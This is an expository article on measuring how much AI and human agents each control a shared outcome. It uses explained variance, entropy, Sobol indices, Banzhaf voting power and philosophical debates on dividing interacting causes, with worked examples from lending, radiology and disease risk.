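# Apportioning control over outcomes among interacting AI and human agents

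## What is divided when control is shared

Apportioning control means saying how much each of several agents determined a result they produced together. Statisticians have long studied a version of this question, how much each input to a model contributes to the variation in its output, and game theorists have studied how the members of a team should split what the team earns. The question now comes up wherever people and AI systems work on the same decision. Most of the methods start from the idea that an agent had more control if holding its action fixed removes more of the case-to-case variation in outcomes.

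*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a licensed small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. An AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve an application and at what amount, interest rate and term. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Across 18,490 approved loans, the AI's recommended amounts averaged 126,947 yuan and the officers' final amounts averaged 161,846 yuan. In a quarter of the loans, the final amount was at least five times the AI's recommendation, and in another quarter it was at least 10% lower. How much control over the loan amounts did the AI have, and how much did the officers have?

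### Actions, outcomes and explained variance

An *action* is what an agent does in one case. It varies from case to case, so it is a random variable. The *outcome*, Y, is the result the agents produce together. It can be a number, such as a loan amount, or a category, such as approved or denied.

The division of control depends on what is recorded as the action. The officers in Zhejiang file a final amount. If that amount is recorded as the officer's action, the officer accounts for the whole outcome by definition, because the action and the outcome are the same number. Recording the officer's adjustment to the AI's figure allows the AI to account for part of the outcome. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, built the adjustment into the interface. In their field experiment with 428 trade creditors (firms that let their customers pay later), a random half got a slider that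 started at the machine's recommended credit line and could be moved up or down. The natural action to record is then how far the creditor moved the slider, and in which direction, with zero for leaving it alone.

The *variance* of the outcome, Var(Y), is the average squared distance of Y from its mean; its square root is the standard deviation. The *conditional expectation* E[Y | A] is the average of Y over those cases in which an agent took the action A. It changes as A changes, so it has a variance of its own. The law of total variance connects the two:

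Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the conditional averages. The second is the variance that remains, on average, among cases with the same action. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains the intuition that if one input dominates the outcome, little variation is left once that input is known, and the first term makes up most of the total.

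A toy version of the loan case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the AI proposes 100 or 200 (in thousands of yuan), equally often, and that the officer raises or lowers the proposal by 20%, equally often and regardless of what the AI proposed. The final amount is then 80, 120, 160 or 240, with a mean of 150 and a variance of 3,500. The law splits this total as follows:

Var(E[Y | proposal]) = variance of the two averages, 100 and 200 = 2,500

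E[Var(Y | proposal)] = average of the two remaining variances, 400 and 1,600 = 1,000

The *explained variance* of a group of agents is the first of these terms, with A replaced by the whole group's actions: Var(E[Y | actions of the group]). For the AI alone it is 2,500, or 71% of the total. For the officer alone it is 900, because the final amount averages 180 after a raise and 120 after a cut. For the two together it is the full 3,500.

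*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) interprets the fraction for a single input as the expected reduction in output variance if one could fix that input. The reduction is an expectation because it depends on the value at which the input is fixed. An AI that always proposed 200 would leave a variance of 1,600, and one that always proposed 100 would leave 400; the 1,000 is an average over the proposals the AI actually makes. In less tidy examples, fixing an action at an unlucky value can even increase the variance. The toy officer does not react to the AI, so learning the proposal and setting it from outside are equivalent. Real officers do react, so the two differ, as the section on interventions discusses.

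### Why variance, and what to use for categories

Variance is attractive mainly because it splits exactly into an explained and an unexplained part. It also relates directly to prediction, since explained variance equals the fall in average squared error when one predicts the outcome from the known actions instead of the overall mean (Cho and Joseph, 2026, *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*). In the toy loan case, guessing 150 for every loan gives an average squared error of 3,500, which someone who sees the AI's proposal can reduce to 1,000. Changing the currency leaves every share the same, but taking logarithms raises the AI's share in this case from 71% to about 75%.

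Variance does not capture the level of lending. The officers in Zhejiang added 34,899 yuan per loan on average. If they had added exactly that sum to every recommendation, the lender would have lent a good deal more, but the variance would not have changed and the officers' explained variance would have been zero. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reports an old distinction by Achen between "level importance" and "dispersion importance", along with his view that the second is not usually of interest. The objection has some force, since a lender cares how much it lends. But measuring an agent's effect on the level requires a baseline, such as what the officers would otherwise have added, and the choice of baseline is open to dispute. Variance avoids this problem because it compares the cases with one another. It is the right measure for explaining why one applicant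 got more than another, but not why applicants as a whole got so much.

Another objection to variance-based measures is that they assume variance is a sensible measure of uncertainty, which it may not be for badly skewed outcomes. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) discusses this objection, with an example in which a variance-based index ranks two inputs as equally important, while measures that use the whole distribution of the outcome rank one of them higher.

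One of those measures is *entropy*, which also serves where the outcome is a category and has no mean to be distant from. If the category y occurs with probability p(y), the entropy of the outcome is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A decision with two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. The counterpart of an agent's explained share is (H(Y) − E[H(Y | A)]) / H(Y), the fraction of the outcome's entropy that learning the agent's action removes on average. The numerator is the *mutual information* between action and outcome.

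The two measures can give different shares even for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the AI recommends approval for half of all applications, and the officer follows it nine times out of ten, whether it recommends approval or rejection. Learning the recommendation cuts the entropy of the final decision from 1 bit to 0.47, so the AI's share is 53%. If the decision is coded as 1 or 0, learning the recommendation cuts its variance from 0.25 to 0.09, so the share is 64%. Both figures describe the same AI and officer, so a share is hard to interpret unless the measure is also given.

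### Variance explained and variance removed

"Reduction in variance" can refer to either of two quantities. Explained variance is how much less the outcome would vary, in the system as it stands, for someone who knew a given agent's action. The agent's *steadying effect* is how much its presence reduces the outcome's variance compared with a system without it.

The officers who handled the Zhejiang loans seem to have greatly narrowed the spread of the AI's recommended amounts. The recommended amounts had a standard deviation of 97,540 yuan and the final amounts one of 50,632, so the variance fell by about 73%. Adjustments unrelated to the recommendations would have increased the variance, so the officers must have added more to the AI's low figures than to its high ones. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues observed only loans that officers approved, and the AI had advised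 denying 61% of them. Without the officers, most of these loans would not have been made.

This fall in variance is about 2.7 times the entire variance of the final amounts, so it cannot be a share of that variance. An officer who set every loan to 150,000 yuan would reduce the variance as much as possible, leaving none for anyone's actions to explain.

Information theory has a parallel account of steadying, with entropy in place of variance. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats control as lowering the entropy of a system's state, and distinguishes open-loop control, which acts without measuring the state, from closed-loop control, which measures first. The central theorem, as stated in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), is that one closed-loop action can remove at most the maximum entropy that open-loop control can remove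 plus the mutual information between the controller and the state. Each bit that a controller learns about the system therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy.

Until the section on control that leaves little variance to explain, "reduction in variance" means explained variance.

### Control as reaching a goal

Most everyday uses of the word "control" involve what someone wanted, which explained variance does not measure. Shepherd notes in *The Contours of Control* that philosophers constantly rely on the concept but seldom define it. He proposes that an agent's degree of control over an intention is its success rate across a large and well-selected set of circumstances in which it tries to carry that intention out. If Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 such circumstances and hits it 11 times, his degree of control over hitting the bullseye is 0.11. If he lands within one inch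 46 times, his degree of control by that looser standard is 0.46. A single success is weak evidence of control. In Shepherd's example, a hopeless batter named Frankie shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. His swing had the causal power to produce the home run he intended, but he had next to no control over it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach a similar definition from cybernetics and management theory. They define being in control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. The last condition excludes cases like the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does. Their recurring example is a thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C. They also draw on the cyberneticist Ashby, who described a regulator as a mechanism that counteracts disturbances to keep certain variables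 within bounds. This comes close to the steadying effect, but only where the goal is a steady value, whereas a lender may want its loan amounts to differ widely, as long as they differ in the right way.

By these accounts, explained variance can be high when an agent lacks control and low when the agent has it. If the officer in the toy example chose between raising and lowering by tossing a coin, the officer's explained variance would still be 900, but Shepherd would find about as much control there as in Frankie's swing. The thermostat has control but low explained variance, because the better it works, the less the room temperature varies.

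The main reason to divide variance is that an outcome's variance has a definite total, so one can at least ask how to split it. Control in the goal-reaching sense has no fixed total. Two agents who want the same loan to go through may each get their way nine times in ten, and it would be odd to add the two rates. Chin and colleagues argue along these lines that people can lose control through disruption by AI without any AI gaining it. Both approaches depend on the choice of cases. Shepherd's needs a well-selected set of circumstances, and explained variance depends on how much each agent's action happens to vary. If the AI receives a run of near-identical applicants, its explained variance will shrink even though the model is the same.

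### What one might ask of a division

There is no accepted theory of how to split the total. Grömping concluded in 2015 that the available measures all had "a heuristic touch". Researchers instead list criteria that a split should meet, and four of these matter most for agents who share an outcome.

- The shares add up to the whole. Explained variances of single agents need not: in the toy case they come to 2,500 + 900 = 3,400, which is 100 short.
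- No share is negative. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, an article of 2007, calls this demand and the previous one indispensable, and on these grounds rejects an older method whose shares always add up but sometimes fall below zero.
- An agent with no effect gets nothing. This sounds safe, but it depends on what counts as an effect. Grömping points out that a variable can have a coefficient of zero in a regression and still influence the outcome through the other variables. An AI whose proposal shapes the officer's figure, when only that figure goes into the contract, is in this position.
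- Like agents get like shares. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives the exact condition: if adding one agent to any group always yields the same value as adding the other, the two receive the same share.

Each demand is reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose a second AI copies the first one's proposals exactly and nobody reads its output. Adding the copy to any group of agents explains as much of the variance as adding the original, so the two should get equal shares. But the copy has no effect, so it should get nothing. Both demands can be met only if the original also gets nothing, which attributes all the variance to the officer. More data of the same kind would not help because, as Cho and Joseph note, the joint distribution of perfectly correlated inputs and the outcome does not determine which input enters the equation.

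A weaker form of the conflict remains when the correlation is strong but not perfect. Shapley effects average the explained variance an agent adds over all orders of adding agents. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes how they can give a sizeable share to a variable that does not appear in the model's equations. Researchers call this "Shapley's joke", and the later sections on correlated actions and on interventions cover similar cases.

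## Sobol indices: separate and joint influence

In the toy loan case, the variances explained by the AI and the officer separately added up to 100 less than the total. The missing 100 comes from the way their actions combine. A 20% adjustment moves a proposal of 100 by 20 and a proposal of 200 by 40, so the size of the officer's effect depends on what the AI proposed. *Sobol indices*, which the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced for studying mathematical models, separate these joint effects from the effects each agent has alone.

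The standard theory assumes that the agents act independently, so knowing what some of them did does not help predict what the others did. The toy officer fits this assumption, but real agents often do not. The section on correlated actions covers those cases.

### Splitting the outcome into terms

Let A be the AI's action and H the human's, and let a fixed rule turn the two into an outcome, Y = f(A, H). Start from the mean outcome, f₀ = E[Y]. Next, work out how far the average outcome lies above or below that mean for each action of the AI, and for each action of the human:

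f_A = E[Y | A] − f₀

f_H = E[Y | H] − f₀

Whatever these three pieces leave over is the *interaction term*:

f_AH = Y − f₀ − f_A − f_H

The four pieces add up to Y by construction. In the loan case, f₀ is 150, f_A is 50 for a high proposal and −50 for a low one, and f_H is 30 for a raise and −30 for a cut. When the officer raises a high proposal, the first three pieces add up to 230 but the actual amount is 240, so the interaction term is 10. It is also 10 when the officer cuts a low proposal and −10 in the other two cases, so its variance is the missing 100.

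Statisticians have split tables of results this way for a century. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) begins its history of the method with Fisher and MacKenzie's 1923 study of how potato varieties respond to fertilizer, and illustrates the method with made-up yields. The mean yield is 123 kg, the third fertilizer adds 19.4 kg on average, and the first variety yields 1.1 kg less than average. The expected yield for that variety with that fertilizer is therefore 141.3 kg. The yield in the table is 151.8 kg, and the extra 10.5 kg is the interaction, meaning that the fertilizer raises this variety's yield by more than it raises yields on average.

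With three or more agents, every group of agents has a term. A group's term is the average outcome given the group's actions, minus the mean and the terms of all smaller groups inside it. Three agents have 8 terms, counting the mean, and ten agents have 1,024. If the outcome also depends on luck, or on a feature of the case that no agent controls, the rule can include it as another input with its own terms.

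### Why the variances add

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. When the actions are independent, every covariance is zero, so the variances of the terms add up to Var(Y).

The reason is that each term after the mean averages to zero over the action of any agent it involves, whatever the other agents do. For example, the interaction term is Y − f₀ − f_A − f_H. When we average it over H with A fixed, Y averages to f₀ + f_A by the definition of f_A, and f_H averages to zero, so the whole term averages to zero. This requires the agents' actions to be independent. If the human tended to act differently depending on what the AI did, f_H would not generally average to zero at a given value of A.

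Now take any two different terms. At least one agent belongs to one of them and not to the other. Average the product of the two terms over that agent's action first, holding all other actions fixed. One factor stays constant and the other averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well. With the covariances gone,

Var(Y) = V_A + V_H + V_AH

where V_A, V_H and V_AH are the variances of the three terms. V_A is the AI's explained variance from the previous section, and V_H is the human's. For the loans, the equation reads 3,500 = 2,500 + 900 + 100.

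One can also find V_AH by subtracting each member's explained variance from that of the pair. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (Mazo, 2026) builds the theory from such quantities instead of from the decomposition, so it does not need to assume independence. But it also repeats a warning from earlier work that being able to compute such a split does not make it meaningful.

### First-order and total indices

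Each agent gets two numbers. The *first-order index* counts only the agent's own term, and the *total index* adds every interaction in which the agent takes part. For the AI in a team of two,

S_A = V_A / Var(Y)

T_A = (V_A + V_AH) / Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | H)] / Var(Y)

The last expression holds because knowing H removes only V_H. With more agents, an agent's total index is likewise the fraction of the variance that remains, on average, when all the other agents' actions are known.

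The first-order and total indices suit different purposes. An auditor who has time to read only one agent's log and wants to predict outcomes as well as possible should choose the agent with the highest first-order index. A manager who wonders whether an agent makes any difference should look at its total index. *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) describes the total index as the average variability that comes from changing one input while leaving all the others as they are.

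A total index of zero means that the outcome does not depend on the agent, but an agent with a first-order index of zero may still influence the outcome through interactions. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives the example of two chemical elements whose amounts each have a small first-order index but a large joint one, which suggests that compounds containing both elements play an important role.

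Sobol also proved how far a firm can rely on a small total index when it replaces an agent with a fixed action, such as always approving. Whichever action the firm picks, the damage, measured as the average squared change in the outcome divided by the original variance, is at least as large as the agent's total index. If the firm picks at random from the actions the agent normally takes, the damage is less than three times the total index with a probability of at least one half. For a reviewer with a total index of 2%, the damage is therefore at least 2%, and with a random pick it has at least an even chance of being under 6%.

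An agent's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, and the two are equal only if the agent takes part in no interaction. The first-order indices of all agents add up to one minus the share due to interactions. The total indices add up to more than one whenever there are interactions because, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) points out, the sum counts a pair's interaction twice and a trio's three times. So neither set of indices adds up to one unless the outcome is a sum of the agents' separate effects.

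Groups of agents also have indices. The first-order index of a group includes the interactions among its members, so a hospital that uses two AI tools has to treat them as a single agent to find their joint share, rather than add their separate shares.

The decomposition is older than the indices. Owen credits it to Hoeffding in 1948 and notes that Sobol' reached the same result in 1969 by building the terms up from simple functions instead of breaking the outcome down. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990) combined a decomposition theorem with a Monte Carlo (random sampling) algorithm for estimating the influence of any group of variables. In 2001 Sobol' called the indices "more or less evident" and the algorithm the main breakthrough. Homma and Saltelli named the total index in 1996.

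### An AI and a human whose actions multiply

A small example shows both indices at work. Let

Y = 2A + H + AH

where A and H are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of Y is zero. Given A, the terms containing H average out, so f_A = 2A, with variance 4. Given H, the same reasoning leaves f_H = H, with variance 1. The interaction term is AH, whose variance is E[A²]E[H²] = 1. The total variance is 6.

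| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| Human | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Sum | 5/6 | 7/6 |

The first-order indices leave out the interaction, which is worth 1/6, and the total indices count it twice.

The interaction is easier to picture if each action is +1 or −1, with equal probability. When the AI chooses −1, the outcome is −2 whatever the human does. When the AI chooses +1, the outcome is 4 or 0, depending on the human. The AI thus acts like a screening tool that either closes a case or passes it to a person. Given only the human's action, the average outcome is 1 or −1, which has a variance of 1. Given only the AI's action, the remaining variance is 4 if the AI chose +1 and 0 if it chose −1, or 2 on average. Dividing these two variances by the total variance of 6 gives the human's indices of 1/6 and 2/6.

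An agent's first-order index also depends on what the other agents usually do. If the AI's mean action rises from 0 to 1 while its variance stays at 1 and the rule stays the same, the human's average effect on the outcome doubles, because the AI now opens the gate more. The variance of Y becomes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The human's first-order index rises from 1/6 to 4/9, equal to the AI's, and both total indices become 5/9, even though the human behaves as before. An index therefore describes an agent within a particular team over a particular run of cases, and a firm that retrains its AI should expect the human's indices to change too.

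### A majority vote of three

Many systems combine several judgments by voting. Suppose three reviewers, human or AI, each vote to approve (+1) or reject (−1), and the majority decides. Each vote is independent and equally likely to go either way. O’Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, writes the result as a polynomial:

Y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

Three approvals give 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, and two approvals with one rejection give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, as they should. Each of the four terms has a variance of 1/4, and the outcome has a variance of 1, so each reviewer has a first-order index of 1/4. The remaining 1/4 of the variance comes from the interaction among all three reviewers, and there are no pairwise interactions. Each reviewer's total index is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The first-order indices add up to 3/4 and the total indices to 3/2.

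This is the same decomposition as before, which computer scientists call the Fourier expansion. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, show that every function of such votes has exactly one expansion of this kind, and that the function's variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Grabisch and Labreuche (2017), in *A note on the Sobol’ indices and interactive criteria*, proved that Sobol indices give the squares of Fourier coefficients when one extends a yes-or-no game smoothly to the values in between.

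The sums of the first-order and total indices show that the vote involves interactions among more than two voters. According to *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020), if the two sums add up to 2, only pairwise interactions can be present. They add up to 5/6 + 7/6 = 2 in the AI-and-human example and to 9/4 for the vote.

Here, a reviewer's total index is the probability of casting the deciding vote. With the other two votes fixed, the remaining variance is 0 if they agree, because the third vote changes nothing, and 1 if they disagree, because the third vote decides the outcome. The other two reviewers disagree half the time, so the average remaining variance, and therefore the total index, is 1/2.

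Political scientists call this probability the *Banzhaf measure* of voting power. According to O'Donnell, Penrose introduced it, the lawyer Banzhaf later rediscovered it, and it has played a role in several US court decisions. *Voting Power Measurement* traces Banzhaf's interest to the principle of "one person, one vote". A member's power under this measure can be far from proportional to the number of votes they hold. If three reviewers have 3, 3 and 1 votes and approval takes 4, any two of them can approve a proposal, so the reviewer with one vote has the same power as each of the others.

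The deciding-vote reading also explains why total indices can add up to more than one. In a 2–1 vote, either member of the majority could have reversed the result, while in a unanimous vote nobody could. Three cases in four produce a split vote, so on average 1.5 reviewers per case could have reversed the result, which is the sum of the total indices. As the panel grows, the first-order index shrinks faster than the total index, because for majority votes of this kind it is the square of the total index. In a panel of 101, each member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, which gives a total index of about 0.08 and a first-order index of about 0.006. Across the panel, the total indices add up to about 8 and the first-order indices to about 0.64.

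The total index matches the chance of casting the deciding vote only when each reviewer is equally likely to approve or reject. Suppose instead that each of the three reviewers independently approves 90% of cases. A reviewer then casts the deciding vote in only 18% of cases, when the other two disagree. But the reviewer's total index is about 60%, higher than before, because it is a share of the variance in the panel's decisions, and that variance is small when the panel approves 97% of cases. A firm whose reviewers approve nearly everything should report both figures, since 18% and 60% give very different impressions of the same reviewer. The figures change again if reviewers copy one another, as the section on correlated actions shows.

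### Estimating the indices by re-running the system

With three yes-or-no votes, one can list all eight combinations and compute the indices exactly. For larger systems, one estimates them by sampling, usually with the *pick-freeze* method, which involves running the system, then running it again with some actions held fixed and the others redrawn.

We can estimate the AI's first-order index from pairs of runs that share the AI's action but draw everyone else's actions independently. Only the shared action can make the two outcomes tend to be high or low together, so their covariance equals the AI's explained variance. In the example above, the paired outcomes are 2A + H + AH and 2A + H′ + AH′, where H′ is a fresh draw of the human's action. Every term that contains H or H′ averages out of the covariance, which leaves 4.

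To find an agent's total index, one does the reverse, holding everyone else's action fixed and redrawing only that agent's. Half the average squared difference between the two outcomes is the variance that the agent accounts for, including interactions. Redrawing the human's action in the example changes the outcome by (1 + A)(H − H′). The average square of this change is 4, and half of that is 2. Dividing by the total variance of 6 gives the human a total index of 2/6.

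Sobol's scheme takes three runs per trial to estimate both indices for one agent or one group. Covering all n agents takes n + 2 runs per trial. Two of these use completely separate draws, and each of the other n takes one agent's action from the second draw and the rest from the first. With five agents and 10,000 trials, that makes 70,000 runs. Halving the sampling error takes about four times as many trials. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli say each index usually takes between 10,000 and 100 million samples. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) reports that pick-freeze estimates have been proved consistent and asymptotically normal, so they approach the true value as trials accumulate and can be given ordinary confidence intervals.

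Small first-order indices are the hardest to estimate. In Owen's example, a model of a piston, the estimates for two temperatures were slightly below zero, though a true first-order index cannot be negative. Estimates of total indices are never negative when computed from squared differences, as above.

An analyst can avoid sampling for some systems. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli compute exact Sobol indices for Bayesian networks, which link variables through tables of conditional probabilities. They demonstrated the method on three networks from project risk management and reliability engineering. It would suit a human-AI process already modelled as a Bayesian network.

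Re-running is harder with people than with software. If every run needed a fresh half-hour interview like those of the loan officers in Zhejiang, 10,000 trials of three runs would take 15,000 hours. When a known rule turns the actions into the outcome, as in the toy loan case and the vote, an analyst can instead take the AI's proposal from one recorded case and the officer's adjustment from another, and compute the amount the two would have produced. This shortcut fails if officers adjust in response to the AI's proposal. The Zhejiang officers seem to have added more to low recommendations than to high ones, so shuffling their records would attach large increases to recommendations that were already high, and the resulting indices would describe loans that the lender never made.

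## Whether a joint effect can be divided at all

The Sobol decomposition gives the size of an interaction but does not assign it to any agent. In the toy loan case the interaction is small, 100 out of 3,500. In other systems it can be a third of the variance or all of it, and anyone measuring each agent's control must decide how to count it. One long-standing view is that a joint effect has no parts that belong to individual agents.

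In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argued against the idea that nature contributes more to farming than to manufacturing. He wrote that when two conditions are equally necessary for a result, it is meaningless to assign each a share of it. He compared this to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty.

### The argument in steps

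The best-known modern version comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of an article from 1974, attacked the way researchers read heritability, the share of a trait's variance that goes with genetic differences. If two men lay bricks for a wall, he wrote, we can fairly count the bricks each man laid. But when one man makes the mortar and his partner does the laying, comparing the amount of mortar with the number of bricks tells us nothing about who did more. The argument behind the example has three premises and a conclusion:

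1. An agent's contribution to an outcome is the difference its action made.
2. When actions interact, the size of that difference depends on what the other agents did.
3. No particular setting of the other agents' actions is the right one to measure from.
4. So no definite amount of the outcome belongs to any one agent, and every split is a convention.

In the toy loan example, suppose one loan is 80 because the AI proposed 100 and the officer cut it by 20%, and another is 240 because the AI proposed 200 and the officer raised it by 20%. The gap is 160. If we switch the AI's proposal first, the loan goes from 80 to 160, and the officer's raise then takes it to 240, so each accounts for 80. If we switch the officer's action first, the officer accounts for 40 and the AI for 120. The order therefore determines which of them is credited with 40 of the 160. Had the officer added or subtracted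 a flat 30 instead, the AI would account for 100 and the officer for 60 in either order, as with the two bricklayers.

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) opens with a question that has an answer: whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force. Neither force depends on the other, and the total force is their sum. Premise 2 is therefore false for the particle, but it is true for the loans and for any process in which one agent can block or rescale what another does.

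In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), the philosopher Robert Northcott argues that contributions are meaningful even though they depend on what one measures from. (ANOVA, the analysis of variance, is the older statistical technique that Sobol indices extend.) He defines a cause's strength as the level of the effect with the cause minus its level with a stated alternative, under the same background conditions. In his made-up example, a genetically modified plant on expensive fertilizer grows to 85 units. It would have reached 55 on average fertilizer, and a normal breed would have reached 80 on the expensive fertilizer. Relative to those alternatives, the fertilizer contributed 30 and the breed 5. Other alternatives would give other numbers, but Northcott thinks this is true of all causal claims and no special problem for interacting causes. He suspects that people who refuse to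 compare genes with environment are implicitly using absence as the alternative. A plant without genes and a plant without an environment both have a height of zero, so each cause gets credit for the full height.

This is a good reply to the claim that contributions have no size, but it does not produce a division. In the absence example, the two contributions add up to twice the height of the plant. The objection therefore still applies to shares that must add up to the whole, and apportioning control requires shares of that kind.

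Philosophers also disagree about whether one cause of a single event can be more of a cause than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, imagine that one of them had the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. They see no sensible way to choose which of these measures contribution. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that a measure can be useful without being the only one, though they agree that such degrees cannot settle moral responsibility. This dispute is only about single events. Baron and colleagues find it plausible that causes differ in strength across a population, which is the kind of difference explained variance measures.

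### Joint approval and disagreement

Suppose an AI and a human decide independently on a loan, each equally likely to approve or reject it, and the loan goes ahead only if both approve. If the outcome is coded as 1 when the loan goes ahead and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1/4 and its variance is 3/16. The average outcome is 1/2 when the AI approves and 0 when it rejects. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so the AI's decision alone accounts for a third of the total variance. The human's decision alone accounts for another third, and the interaction between the two decisions accounts for the rest.

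Suppose that a clinic sends a scan to a senior radiologist whenever the AI and the first human reader disagree about it. Logicians call this rule *exclusive or*. If the two readings are again independent and evenly split, half of the scans go to the senior radiologist whatever the AI's reading is. Neither reading alone helps predict whether a scan will be sent, but the two together determine it.

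| Outcome | AI alone | Human alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The two disagree | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a single approved loan, the objection looks correct. Either agent could have stopped it, so each made all the difference. The disagreement rule is harder still, because either reader could have changed the outcome for every scan, whether or not it went to the senior radiologist. Both readers have a first-order index of 0, which would suggest that neither matters, and a total index of 1, which would suggest that each controls everything.

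One reply is to ask only about changes in variance. If we fixed the human's decision at a value drawn from their usual ones, the variance of loan approvals would fall by a third on average. This answer is definite even though the two decisions interact. Lewontin thought that asking such questions quietly replaces the object under study with "a totally different object". He was right that the question is different, but *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) allows that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population even where it makes no sense to split the credit in a single case.

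The question does need careful wording. Lewontin criticised the psychologist Arthur Jensen for describing genetic variance as the variation that would remain if the environment were held constant, because that variation depends on which environment is chosen. Joint approval raises the same problem. If the human approves everything, the outcome is the AI's decision, and its variance rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4. If the human rejects everything, the variance falls to zero. The average of these two variances is 1/8, two-thirds of the original, but neither policy produces that value.

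### Reporting the interaction or dividing it

Another reply is to list the interaction separately, as in the table above. Information theorists do something similar with *synergy*, the information about an outcome that is available only from several sources together. Under the disagreement rule, each reading alone carries no information about the outcome, but the two together carry one bit. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) treats synergy as a property of how the parts relate to the whole, which fits the view that it belongs to no single agent.

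Reporting the joint effect as a separate item is the most faithful option for two or three agents, but the number of interactions grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents have 45 possible pairwise interactions and 1,013 in all. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work on the internal components of language models in which researchers computed synergy only for pairs because a full decomposition was intractable. A separate item also does little to help people who have to split a bill.

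When a cost or a duty must be shared anyway, one can divide the interaction by a stated rule. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) sets out a general scheme based on *Harsanyi dividends*. A group's dividend is its value minus the dividends of the smaller groups inside it. If value means explained variance and the actions are independent, the dividends are the variances of the Sobol terms. A weight system then splits each group's dividend among its members, using nonnegative fractions that add up to one. Equal fractions give Shapley's rule, the subject of the next section.

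Under joint approval, splitting the interaction equally gives each agent half of the variance, while assigning all of it to the AI gives the AI two-thirds and the human one-third. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the shares add up to the total under every valid weight system, so requiring a complete division does not determine which rule to use. Crediting agents in sequence does not determine the rule either, because the agent credited last gets the interaction. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) write in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* that dependence on the order "introduces arbitrariness".

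The choice of rule can decide who comes out as the main cause. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, divide responsibility for lung cancer in a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. The risk was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If the two effects simply added, the risk with both would be 1.50%, so most of it comes from the combination. Assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone, 85% of the cancers among workers with both exposures would not have occurred without smoking, and 79% would not have occurred without asbestos. Since these figures add up to 164%, they cannot serve as shares. Luo and colleagues therefore compare four rules:

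| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only active causes count, and joint causes split equally | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| More weight on the worker's own vulnerability | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| More weight on smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| More weight on the workplace | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

The risks are the same in every row. The workplace rule suits a court that considers negligent asbestos exposure more blameworthy than smoking, but data on cancer cannot show whether it is. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to legal and moral analysis. A firm dividing the cost of an AI failure with its supplier therefore has a reason to agree on the rule beforehand, while neither side knows whom it will favour.

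### Shares that hold only for the cases studied

Lewontin also objected that the analysis of variance is local, meaning its results depend on the mix of genes and environments in the population studied. A trait with a heritability of 1.0 can still change completely after a simple change in the environment.

The same is true of agents. If the AI and the human in the joint-approval case each approve 90% of applications instead of half, under the same rule, their first-order indices rise from 33% to 47% each and the interaction shrinks from 33% to 5%. An analyst who saw only these cases might conclude that the two agents work almost separately. Lewontin warned that data from a narrow range of environments usually lead researchers to underestimate interactions severely. Under the disagreement rule, a change in one agent can change only the other's share. If the AI in the clinic flags 90% of scans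 instead of half, while the human still flags half, the human's first-order index rises from 0 to 64% and the AI's stays at 0.

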